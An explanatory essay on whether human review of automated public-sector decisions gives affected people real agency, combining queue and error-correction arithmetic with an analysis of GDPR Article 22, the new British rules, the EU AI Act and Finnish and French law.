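# Whether human review restores agency to people who challenge automated government decisions

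## Automated decisions, the right to a second look, and the arithmetic of volume

Governments use software to refuse benefits, raise debts, set levels of care and flag names on voter rolls. An automated decision is an official decision about a person in which software determines the outcome, whether or not an official formally signs it. The usual safeguard is human review, in which a person takes a fresh look at a decision that somebody has challenged. The value of a legal right to review, for the person who uses it, depends on what the reviewer may see and change. It also depends on the volume of cases, because these decisions are part of mass administration, the handling of very large numbers of similar cases by standard rules and procedures.

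### The path of one refusal

A hypothetical agency pays a benefit to people on low incomes. A woman applies and declares her earnings. The agency's software looks for her in the tax office's records (a data match) and finds a higher figure, which belongs to someone else with the same name. The software compares that figure with the income limit and refuses her claim without any official seeing the decision.

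The agency then sends a notice, a letter or message announcing the outcome. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, treat such letters as the point at which state power becomes open to challenge, and argue that people cannot meaningfully challenge a decision that nobody can explain. If the agency tells the woman only that her income is too high, she may suspect a mistake, but she needs the figure and its source to see that the earnings are not hers.

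Australian administrative law has a well-developed version of the remaining steps, which *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2019) presents as a model for challenges to algorithms. An affected person can ask for a statement of reasons, which should contain the findings of fact, the evidence behind them and the reasons for the decision. The authority that made the decision usually reviews it first (internal review), followed by a tribunal, court or other independent body (external review). A tribunal that reviews the merits looks at facts, law and policy and can make a fresh decision, so it could read the woman's payslips and award the benefit. A court on judicial review considers only whether the agency decided lawfully and, if it did not, can order it to decide again. Lyons and colleagues also ask whether an algorithm might carry out the internal review, and whether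 it would simply reach the same result. In the woman's case it would, because a second match against the same tax record produces the same refusal.

In many agencies, software produces a score, a flag or a recommended amount, and an official decides. An official with a long list of cases may approve whatever the software produces, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The software has then determined the outcome, and the decision counts as automated even though an official signed it. Lawmakers try to distinguish these decisions from human ones by asking whether there was meaningful human involvement, which requires a person with the authority, information and time to reach a different result. Advisory software can also make a decision harder to challenge. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*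 (Huang and Grote, 2026) points out that the claimant has to find out how the official used the recommendation, since an official can misuse a sound one or correct a bad one.

### What agency requires

Agency, in this setting, is a person's practical power to understand a decision, answer it and get it changed in time to matter. That gives three tests for any system of review:

1. The person can learn the reason for the decision.
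2. The person can put new facts to someone with the power to change the result.
3. The person gets the answer in time.

A system has to pass all of them. A sympathetic official who listens to the woman but isn't allowed to change the award gives her very little. What counts as "in time" depends on her circumstances, since she could wait four months for a back-payment if she had savings but not if her rent were overdue.

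Philosophers and computer scientists have recently tried to define what information a person needs to challenge a decision. Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a person can use to demand that a decision be revoked. The evidence must be strong enough to trigger a review, but not necessarily to win it, which seems right given how little of the file the person usually holds. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) separates contestability from recourse, which is advice on how to change oneself to get a different answer next time. Recourse assumes that the refusal was correct. Telling the woman to reapply when her income falls would not help, because her income is already low. The paper lists three kinds of evidence as grounds for reversal: wrong data about the person, relevant facts that the model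 left out, and disagreement among equally well-supported models. Her payslips are evidence of the first kind. Both definitions mostly concern the reasons test, and a person with excellent evidence may still find nobody with the power or the time to act on it.

A separate question is whether a successful challenge changes anything for others. If the agency's software confuses people who share a name, correcting one woman's record does not help the others. Systemic correction means repairing every decision affected by a fault, including those nobody challenged. Lyons and colleagues warn that reviews of individual decisions may not reveal a fault embedded in an algorithm, and they look to ombudsmen and audits to find such faults. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes linking individual appeals to systemic correction through a public register of appeals, their outcomes and the rule changes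 that followed, along with periodic reviews of recurring issues. People can also challenge together, but an individual right of review gives the woman no standing to speak for the other people affected by the faulty match. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between individual and collective challenges, based on interviews with 14 experts on the regulation and design of AI.

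### Queues

An agency has to plan for requests in bulk, and the planning starts from a comparison of two quantities:

*Incoming reviews = decisions × adverse share × contest rate*

*Review capacity = reviewers × cases each can finish*

The contest rate is the share of adverse decisions that people challenge. Suppose an agency makes 1,000,000 decisions a year and refuses 20% of claims, and 5% of the people it refuses ask for a review. The agency then receives 10,000 review requests a year. If it employs 40 reviewers who can each close 250 files a year, including the files of people who drop out, it has just enough reviewers to handle the requests.

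Now the agency buys faster software and makes 2,000,000 decisions a year. The refusal share and the contest rate stay the same, so 20,000 requests arrive, and the 40 reviewers still close 10,000. At the end of the year 10,000 people are waiting, and the last in line will wait a year. After a second year the queue is 20,000 and the wait is two years. The software is as accurate as before and the reviewers are as careful, but the system now fails the test of timeliness. Managers could press each reviewer to close 500 files a year instead of 250. In a 1,600-hour working year, that would cut the time per file from 6.4 hours to 3.2, and reviewers would probably miss more.

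Something similar happened in Britain's asylum system, where officials make the decisions. The Home Office worked through a backlog of first decisions, and many of the people it refused appealed. The tribunal received around 61,000 appeals in 2024–25, according to the National Audit Office's *Four critical requirements needed for a fair efficient asylum system*. By 2026 a record 104,400 appeals were waiting, nearly double the figure of a year earlier, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. The National Audit Office's *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025) found that recent reforms had improved one area but "shunted problems elsewhere", and that speed had sometimes come at the expense of the quality of decisions. Poorer first decisions give more people a reason to appeal, which adds to the tribunal's workload.

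Long waits in a queue also add to later demand. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) models the telephone lines through which Missouri interviewed applicants for food aid. Callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue, and nearly half of all denials resulted from missed interviews rather than a finding that the applicant was ineligible. A federal judge held that this violated procedural due process, the American constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure before the state takes away something a person is entitled to. The staffing formula in federal guidance assumes that callers who hang up never call back. Applicants for food aid do call back, because they have no alternative, so each abandoned call adds to the later load and the formula recommends too few staff.

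The steady state of their model is rather grim. When more new applicants arrive than the staff can serve, after allowing for existing recipients who call to renew, the queue stops growing only once enough people give up for good:

*People who give up for good per day = new applicants per day − new applicants the staff can serve per day*

A manager who watched only the queue's length would see it level off and might conclude that the problem was under control. The Missouri phone lines handled applications, but claimants chasing a stalled review also call back and eventually stop calling.

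More staff do shorten a queue. Officials at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) decide claims for the Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, and call the department's internal review a mandatory reconsideration. In a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment*, the government said that it had cleared more of these reviews than it had received since October 2025, and that this coincided with an increase in decision-making staff. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) reports 74,000 requests and 91,000 clearances in the quarter to April 2026. The median wait on new claims fell to 43 days, from 87 in October 2025.

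### Errors that nobody challenges

A short queue helps only the people who join it. To see how many mistakes a system of review puts right, one has to follow the people it has wronged:

*Share of wrong decisions corrected = chance that a wronged person challenges × chance that the challenge is completed × chance that the reviewer then finds the error*

Before its expansion, the invented agency issues 200,000 refusals a year. If one in ten is wrong, 20,000 people are wrongly refused. If 10% of them challenge the decision, the agency receives 2,000 requests, and if half of those people see the process through, 1,000 reach a reviewer's decision. If reviewers find the error in 40% of those cases, they correct 400, or 2% of the wrong refusals (10% × 50% × 40%). The other 19,600 people remain wrongly refused.

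If reviewers never missed an error, the share of errors corrected would rise only to 5%. If instead every wronged person challenged the decision, and the other two rates stayed the same, it would rise to 20%.

Agencies usually have figures for the reversal rate, the share of completed reviews that change the decision, but this is a poor measure of how many errors get corrected. In the invented agency, 10,000 people ask for a review, most of whom were correctly refused. If half of the requests reach completion and reviewers overturn only real errors, they reverse 400 decisions out of 5,000, or 8%. A minister could truthfully announce that 92% of reviews had upheld the original decision, even though 98% of the agency's errors remained uncorrected. Daw and colleagues take up the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw's argument, from a study of American disability insurance, that burdensome appeals reveal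 only a small fraction of an agency's errors, so fairness has to come from how the whole system performs.

DWP's figures show the same narrowing in practice, though officials made the decisions. Between January 2021 and December 2025, they made 3.6 million initial decisions after an assessment. Claimants requested reconsideration of 20% of them, and 16% of completed reconsiderations changed the award. Claimants appealed 7% of the initial decisions. Tribunals overturned 65% of the cases they heard, which was 3% of all initial decisions.

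The 65% figure can't be extended to unchallenged decisions, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to persist, and a tribunal may see evidence that the first official never had. Still, only 34% of completed reconsiderations led to an appeal, so even if every appeal came from somebody whose award had not changed, about three in five of the people who got nothing from reconsideration stopped there. Nobody knows how many of them would have won, so calculating the corrected share for a real agency would require checking a sample of unchallenged decisions.

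### Who challenges

The 10% in the example is invented, but there are good reasons to expect a low figure. Administrative burden is the time, knowledge and money a person needs to deal with an authority, and the stress of doing so. *Administrative Burdens and Inequality in Policy Implementation* (Herd, Hoynes and colleagues, 2023) divides it into learning, compliance and psychological costs. The woman with the wrong tax record has to discover that a review exists and when the deadline falls. She has to find payslips and perhaps spend an afternoon on hold, and she may worry that a dispute will put her other payments at risk. Some people weigh all this and decide not to ask for a review. Lyons and colleagues describe a survey of 519 social media users by Sarah Myers West, in which 245 chose not to appeal against the removal of their posts. Some did not know how to appeal, and some expected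 no reply.

Herd and colleagues think that in many programmes such hurdles screen out the people in greatest need, because getting past a complicated procedure takes education, money, health, a reliable telephone and free time, and those people have the least of these. They disagree with a school of economists that has defended the hurdles as "ordeals", on the theory that those who need help most will put up with the most trouble to get it. The evidence Herd and colleagues collect is fairly strong. When Tennessee made families renew children's health cover by post, on a 49-page form, almost 250,000 children lost it, most of them because the form came back late, incomplete or not at all. Closures of American social security offices reduced access most for people with lower incomes, less education and more severe disabilities. These findings concern applications and renewals, but an appeal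 requires the same resources. It also comes just after the refusal has taken away some of the money that might have paid for them, so the people whom a wrong decision harms most may well be the least likely to contest it.

Chatbots have begun to reduce some of these burdens. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that agencies themselves could offer AI systems that explain a decision, the evidence that would strengthen a case and the steps of an appeal, as a partial remedy for claimants who cannot afford a lawyer. It adds that the explanation must reflect the agency's actual reasons and must not be used to discourage appeals. Many people already use chatbots without waiting for their agency to offer one. Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026) relays British councils' accounts of a marked rise in parking appeals and of complaints that have grown from about two pages to about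 twenty, some citing invented law. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* laments that the effort of complaining no longer filters out spurious complaints, but the research on burden suggests that it filtered out many good ones too. In the two formulas, easier drafting raises both the chance that a wronged person challenges and the contest rate. Longer files reduce the number that each reviewer can finish, and councils get no extra money when complaints rise.

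## European Union and British rules on human intervention

In the European Union, a person's claim to a human reviewer rests mainly on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018. The United Kingdom kept a copy of the article when it left the Union and rewrote it in 2025. The EU's AI Act adds duties for organisations that build or use certain AI systems. Lawmakers wrote all three laws for companies as well as governments, and they sometimes fit government decisions awkwardly.

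### Article 22, step by step

The first paragraph, which DPO Centre's *Article 22* reproduces, gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, divides this into three conditions: a decision about an individual, automated processing as its only basis, and a serious enough effect. In the earlier example, a woman's benefit claim failed because software matched her to someone else's earnings. Her case meets all three conditions, since the refusal changes her legal position and no official saw it.

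Most disputes concern the word "solely". In *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, Ireland's Data Protection Commission describes automated processing as processing without human intervention. Read literally, that would let an agency avoid the article by having an official click "approve". The EU's data protection authorities, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, rejected such a reading in guidelines they completed in 2018. Under the guidelines, an official who routinely applies the computer's result without influencing it doesn't count as human intervention. The official needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should look at all the relevant data.

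Lawyers also disagreed for years about whether Article 22 was a ban or a right that somebody had to invoke. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, pointed out that this has far-reaching consequences for the people affected and for the authorities that use these systems. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has since ruled that the article is a prohibition in principle and applies even if nobody invokes it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains. This matters in mass administration because most people never complain.

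Article 22(2) of the GDPR lets an organisation decide by software alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A benefits agency will nearly always need legal authorisation, because it has no contract with the claimant, and a claimant who needs the money for rent can hardly consent freely.

The third paragraph of Article 22 guarantees at least human intervention by the controller (the organisation responsible for the data), a chance to express one's point of view, and a chance to contest the decision. By its terms, though, it covers only decisions based on a contract or consent. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must contain "suitable measures" to protect the person, but Article 22 does not list them.

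PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, guidance for people who work with personal data, treats the same three rights as the minimum for such laws. The 2023 judgment of the Court of Justice of the EU in *OQ v Land Hessen* supports that view. So the woman should have all three rights, but she depends on a national legislature having written them into a statute. Some legislatures, including those of Finland and France, have written rules specifically for public authorities.

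PANELFIT applies the 2018 guidelines' standard for the first official to the reviewer, and says the reviewer should also consider anything new the claimant provides. Somebody would then have to add the woman's payslips to the file and weigh them against the tax record.

Sarra (2020) argues in *Put Dialectics into the Machine* that the right to contest must mean more than human intervention or a general objection to the result. Sarra sees it as the top of a series of tools for challenging an automated decision, and wants designers to build systems around it. I find the distinction useful because an agency could assign a competent official to the woman's file and still give her no way to dispute the match.

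### Credit scores and the duty to explain

The Court's two main rulings on Article 22 concern private credit scores, but their reasoning also applies to public agencies. In the first, *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, a lender refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The judges held that producing the score is itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract, according to the order as reproduced by the law firm Michalsons.

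According to TLT, another law firm, the evidence that the lender relied "strongly" on the score was that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The judges also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain a score that nobody else could explain. The judges sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring.

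SCHUFA helps people when an official decides their case using a computer's recommendation, because it directs attention to how often the official follows the software. But the case involved two organisations, so a court would have to extend the reasoning to a single agency that produces a score in one office and acts on it in another.

The second ruling concerns the right to an explanation. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit standing too low. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The judgment, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), rests on Article 15, under which people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".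 datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, quotes the central passage, which entitles people to learn the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data.

A company can't comply by handing over a complex formula, because few people could use it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to show how far different personal data would have changed the result. That alone would not tell the woman which figure the agency used or where it came from. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that people must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used, and Article 15 also covers any available information about where the data came from. If an organisation says the answer would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the secret against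 the person's right to the information.

### Passenger data: a human check before anyone complains

Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send passengers' booking details to a police unit in each member state. The unit's software compares the details with databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights organisation challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive, and the Court of Justice ruled on the case, *Ligue des droits humains*, on 21 June 2022.

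The directive requires an official to examine every match individually, by non-automated means, before the unit passes it to the police or another authority. Those authorities may not rely on the automated processing alone to make a decision that harms a passenger legally or affects them significantly. The judges explained that the check mattered because, in 2018 and 2019, reviewers found that the software had wrongly flagged at least five of every six people it identified.

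That figure shows that these reviewers were willing to disagree with the computer most of the time. It measures only the matches they rejected, not how often they wrongly accepted a match or how often the software missed someone.

The judgment also contains unusually concrete instructions for reviewers. Governments must give them clear and precise rules, and each unit must set objective criteria for deciding whether a match points to someone who may be involved in serious crime. The unit must record its reviews and must not pass on a match that gives no reasonable ground for suspicion. The judges also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human control, partly because an official may be unable to work out why such a system flagged someone.

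A flagged passenger gets this review without asking for it. In the earlier formula, the share of errors corrected then depends only on the chance that the reviewer finds the error, and not on the chance that someone starts or completes a challenge. But this kind of review needs more staff. The invented benefits agency issued 200,000 refusals a year, and each reviewer could close 250 files a year, so checking every refusal this way would take 800 reviewers instead of 40.

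Passengers who want to dispute a match are in a weaker position. During the administrative stage, the authorities may withhold the exact criteria, but they must explain enough for passengers to decide whether to go to court. If the case goes to court, the judge, and normally the passenger too, must be able to examine the grounds and the evidence.

### Britain since February 2026

Until this year, Britain's rule was close to the European one. Better Regulation's *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* shows the old text, which had the same three exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025, and its provisions on automated decisions came into force on 5 February 2026, replacing Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D.

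Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated assessment of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Article 22B keeps tight restrictions on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For other data, including earnings, the general ban has gone. An organisation may decide by software alone if it has an ordinary legal basis for using the data and provides the safeguards in Article 22C. (One new legal basis, for a list of "recognised legitimate interests", does not qualify.)

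The organisation must provide four safeguards. It must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. This is in one respect an improvement for someone refused a benefit, because the safeguards now apply directly to decisions that a statute authorises. But the 2025 Act also removed section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which required an organisation to notify people in writing of such decisions and gave them a month to ask for a new one. The organisation then normally had a month to respond. Article 22C has no timetable of its own.

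Article 22D allows a minister, with Parliament's approval, to make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to exclude perfunctory approvals or to accept a fairly limited check as sufficient.

Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, set out its own criteria in the 2023 version of its guidance on AI and data protection. Reviewers must actively check a recommendation rather than routinely apply it. They need real influence over the result, including the authority and competence to go against the software, and they should weigh the recommendation alongside all the available data and any additional factors. The regulator also tells organisations to record how often reviewers accept or reject the system's output. If reviewers nearly always agree and can't show that they assessed the cases, the decisions may count as solely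 automated. This test is probably the most useful of the criteria, because an outsider can check an acceptance rate but not an official's thinking.

### The AI Act: oversight and explanation

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Three of the Act's articles are relevant to human review.

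Article 14 requires providers, the organisations that develop a system or put it on the market, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias and override the result. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also tell people when such a system makes or helps make a decision about them.

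Under Article 86, a person who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system's output has the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even when an official made the final choice, so it covers cases that fall outside Article 22. But it does not oblige anyone to reconsider the decision.

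The Act may not cover the woman's case. It applies to AI systems, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules people wrote. A program that looks up a name, finds an income figure and compares it with a limit may well be excluded, however many claims it refuses. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such exclusion and can apply to decisions made by any kind of automated processing of personal data.

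Most of these duties do not yet apply. The EU's "digital omnibus" is a pair of proposals to simplify its technology laws, and lawmakers have finished the part that amends the AI Act. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for benefits, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations* reports that the main official reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment also softened a general duty to train staff in AI, but Article 26 still requires overseers to be competent and trained, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026).

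It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. A claimant could argue that it has applied since 2 August 2026 because it is outside the chapter that contains Articles 14 and 26. An agency could reply that Article 86 depends on the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which lawmakers postponed.

### The unfinished changes to Article 22

The other half of the omnibus, which is still a proposal, would amend the GDPR. The European Commission wanted to reverse the wording of Article 22 so that it allows organisations to take solely automated decisions when they meet one of the three conditions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this replaces a prohibition with a conditional permission. The Commission also wanted to state that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

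National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, pulled back from the first change. The Council of the EU's May 2026 draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restores the "right not to be subject" wording and moves the point about contracts into a recital, an explanatory passage that can guide judges but is not binding like an article. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, regrets this and considers the Commission's clarification useful.

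The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reported in June that a draft report in Parliament largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions. Legal 500's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) confirmed in late November that talks between the institutions could not start until Parliament had voted. The 2018 text applies for now.

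The dispute over "necessary" concerns contracts, so people who deal with government agencies have less at stake in it than borrowers or job applicants. Agencies use the exception for decisions authorised by law, which is much the same in the current article, the Commission's proposal and the May draft. None of the three versions of the article specifies what human review such a law must provide.

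### An official's signature and a reviewer's deadline

Suppose the agency assigns an official to approve the software's refusals, 300 in a working day of seven and a half hours, or 90 seconds each. If the official simply confirms them, the decisions are still solely automated under the European guidelines and the new British test. But the refusal letter now carries an official's name, and the agency will probably treat the case as a human decision. To claim her right to human intervention, the woman first has to prove that the official's involvement did not count, and she doesn't know that the official had only 90 seconds for her case.

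The rules are harder to apply when an official does a little real work, such as opening each file, checking that the name and date of birth look right, and rejecting the software's result twice a month. A court could find that involvement meaningful. Neither Article 22 nor the British safeguards would then cover the woman, even though software determined the outcome in her case and the official overlooked the mistake. A modest human check at the first stage can therefore deprive people of the right to a better one later.

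None of these laws specifies how many reviewers an agency must employ, and Article 26 of the AI Act expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for oversight. An agency with 40 reviewers could therefore double the number of decisions it makes without adding reviewers, and it would not break any staffing rule.

The rules on deadlines are slightly better. Article 12 of the GDPR gives an organisation one month to report what action it has taken on a request under Articles 15 to 22, with two more months allowed if requests are complex or numerous. If an agency closes 10,000 reviews a year, a three-month limit would allow a queue of about 2,500, whereas the invented agency had 10,000 people waiting after one year of faster software. But an agency could argue that it satisfies Article 12 by sending a letter saying that a review has begun. If the right to review comes from a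 national statute, the agency could also argue that only that statute's deadline applies, if it has one. Enforcement is uncertain too, because the GDPR lets each member state decide whether regulators may fine public authorities.

Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that these laws operate alongside general administrative law, which requires agencies to act fairly and lawfully whether a person or a program made the decision. In many fields a statute also adds a right of appeal. A tribunal that can award the benefit can correct the woman's case without deciding whether the official's 90-second review was meaningful. Courts can sometimes correct a whole system as well. The automated calculation of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, could count two monthly wages in one month when a payday fell near a weekend or bank holiday. Four working mothers won a case about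 this in the Court of Appeal in England in 2020, and the government changed the regulations for others in the same position.

Regulators can also help by demanding records that no claimant could easily obtain, such as how long officials spend on each file and how often they disagree with the software. The Council's May draft would have the European Data Protection Board, the body that coordinates national regulators, issue guidelines on the criteria for Article 22 decisions. Barczentewicz objects to giving the board more influence, partly because courts will rarely review its guidance. The EU's General Court dismissed a challenge to one of the board's opinions because the opinion had no binding legal effect. Because the guidance isn't binding, an agency can also depart from it and leave people who relied on it to argue the point in court.

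The reply is convincing about who can get a decision changed, but much less convincing about when they can. British claimants normally have to ask the Department for Work and Pensions for a mandatory reconsideration before they can appeal to a tribunal, and no statute sets a deadline for the department to complete it.

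## Finland, France and Canada: rules written for public authorities

Finland and France both rely on the exception in Article 22 of the GDPR for decisions that national law authorises. In both countries, software may refuse a claim without human involvement, but a person must handle any challenge to the refusal. Canada, which is outside the GDPR, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal department expects the effects on people to be serious.

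### The objections that led to Finland's law

The Finnish Tax Administration automated much of its work before any statute expressly allowed it. In November 2019 a Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman, who supervises the legality of official action, ruled its procedure unlawful because no precise legislation secured good administration, legal protection and officials' accountability. By then it would have been hard to stop using the software. The Tax Administration was making at least 14.5 million automated decisions a year, according to the Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* (2022), the bill for a general law on automated decisions in public administration.

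Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee (Perustuslakivaliokunta) had raised similar objections in 2018 and 2019 to four bills that would have let individual agencies automate decisions. It restated them in January 2023 in *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 81/2022 vp*, its opinion on the general bill. Section 118 of the constitution makes officials answerable for their official acts, and the committee insisted that this accountability remain meaningful when software makes the decisions. It also considered the GDPR too narrow a basis, because its purpose is to protect personal data, not to secure good administration. The committee thought automation unsuitable for decisions in which officials have wide discretion.

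The point about discretion led to a change in the text. The bill would have let an authority automate any matter that it had assessed in advance as needing no case-by-case judgment. The committee pointed out that legality would then depend on that assessment, even if the case did need judgment. The enacted condition omits the reference to prior assessment, so a claimant can argue that her case needed judgment whatever the authority had assumed. The committee added that proportionality, the principle that official action must not go further than necessary, can require an official to look at the circumstances even when the statute seems clear.

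### A free request, decided by a person

*Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (Suomen säädöskokoelma, 2023) amended Finland's Administrative Procedure Act with effect from 1 May 2023. It lets an authority decide a matter without an official's approval if nothing in it needs case-by-case judgment, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The software must follow rules that people drew up in advance, so Hirvonen (2023) describes the law as covering only rule-based, fully automated decisions.

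An authority may automate a refusal only if the person can ask for rectification of every part of it, free of charge. A human must decide the request, either at the authority that made the decision or at another one that belongs to the same data controller. This is internal review, so the reviewer may be a colleague of whoever wrote the software's rules. The amendments do not specify the reviewer's rank or training, or how much time the reviewer must spend on a file.

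The notice has to state that software made the decision and where to find the authority's reasons for introducing the system. Unlike in ordinary cases, the authority does not have to name somebody who can answer questions about the decision. This exemption is odd, because the woman with the wrong tax record would probably learn more from a five-minute phone call than from a document about the system.

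The rule has at least given agencies a reason to offer review where none existed. The Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle Maahanmuuttoviraston automaattisen päätöksenteon oikaisuvaatimusta koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* proposed letting applicants for certain work-based residence permits request rectification free of charge, so that the Immigration Service could automate those decisions.

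Finland has since loosened the ban on automated rectification. Finnish Customs made 96% of its 3.76 million decisions automatically in 2022. Since January 2024, it has been allowed to grant requests for review automatically too, but an official must issue any refusal.

### Requests and waiting times at the Finnish tax office

The best Finnish figures come from the Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle automaattista päätöksentekoa verotus- ja tulliasioissa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* (2022), the bill that proposed the exceptions for tax and customs. The Tax Administration makes more than 16 million decisions a year. Taxpayers filed about 137,000 requests for rectification in 2020 and 124,000 in 2021, fewer than one per hundred decisions. In personal income tax, 73.5% of the 2020 requests succeeded.

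Neither number is a good measure of error. Many tax decisions accept what the taxpayer declared. Most income tax requests come from people claiming a deduction, such as a travel expense, for the first time, so they are hardly evidence that the software made a mistake.

Late-filing penalties are a better test, because every one is an adverse decision. In 2021 the Tax Administration imposed about 210,000 of them for late returns on self-assessed taxes such as value added tax, almost always by software. Officials decided about 1,700 requests to cancel such penalties that year, or roughly eight for every thousand penalties imposed, and granted about 400 at least in part. The ratio is approximate because some of the requests will have concerned penalties from the year before. Most people who file late presumably know it, so the low rate does not prove that the uncontested penalties were wrong.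 But review that depends on requests has almost no chance of finding errors in penalties that nobody contests.

The people who did ask often waited a long time. The government considers six months a reasonable limit in normal cases. Of the requests decided in January and February 2022, 61% of those on personal income tax met that limit, but only 5% of those on property tax did. A third of the property tax requests took more than a year. The Ombudsman had already criticised the delays. Parliamentary Ombudsman of Finland's *Press releases* lists an October 2021 release on long processing times for income tax requests. According to the tax bill, requests have grown partly because of online filing, and the officials' part of the work is laborious.

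These figures predate the 2023 law, but they explain why the government wanted exceptions so quickly. If software grants the clear cases, officials should have more time for the disputed ones.

Delays matter more in social security. According to the general bill, Kela, the national benefits agency, makes about 200,000 automated decisions a year that stop or adjust basic unemployment allowance, and another 70,000 that stop housing allowance.

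Riikka Koulu and Terhi Esko of the University of Helsinki studied the statements that organisations and others submitted while the government drafted general administrative legislation. The university's account of their work, *Empowering Citizens* in India Education Diary, argues that digital administration turns individuals into "quality controllers". That seems a fair description of a system in which an agency learns of an error mainly when the person it has harmed files a request.

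### France: the Constitutional Council's conditions

France's data protection law of 20 June 2018 also allows authorities to make individual decisions by algorithm alone, but without Finland's restriction to matters that need no judgment. A Senate amendment would have added that restriction. According to its explanatory note, in a copy from the Sénat (2022), an automated decision may leave out relevant circumstances because nobody programmed the algorithm to consider them.

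A group of senators referred the bill to the Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel), which reviews laws before they take effect. They objected that authorities would be handing their rule-making power to algorithms, and that nobody could know which rules applied if the software was self-learning. The Council rejected the challenge in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018). It reasoned that the law lets software apply only rules and criteria that the authority has set in advance, and it relied heavily on the accompanying safeguards.

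The authority must tell the person that an algorithm produced the decision and, on request, disclose the algorithm's main features. If a protected secret prevents that disclosure, the authority may not decide by that algorithm alone. It also may not decide by algorithm alone when the algorithm uses sensitive data, such as data about health or political opinions. The person can bring an administrative appeal, which the authority may not decide by algorithm alone either. The person can then go to court, where the judge can require the authority to reveal how the algorithm works.

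The authority must also control the system well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the system handled the case. The Council therefore concluded that a decision cannot be based solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale had proposed the wording on explanation, and its note gave deep learning as an example of what the wording would exclude.

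The ban is narrow. It does not cover a model whose rules stay fixed after training, although an authority that used a large neural network would struggle to explain its decisions in the detail required. It also applies only when the algorithm decides alone, so an authority may still use self-learning software to advise an official. The ban would not have helped the woman with the wrong tax record, because the software in her case followed a fixed rule that was easy to explain.

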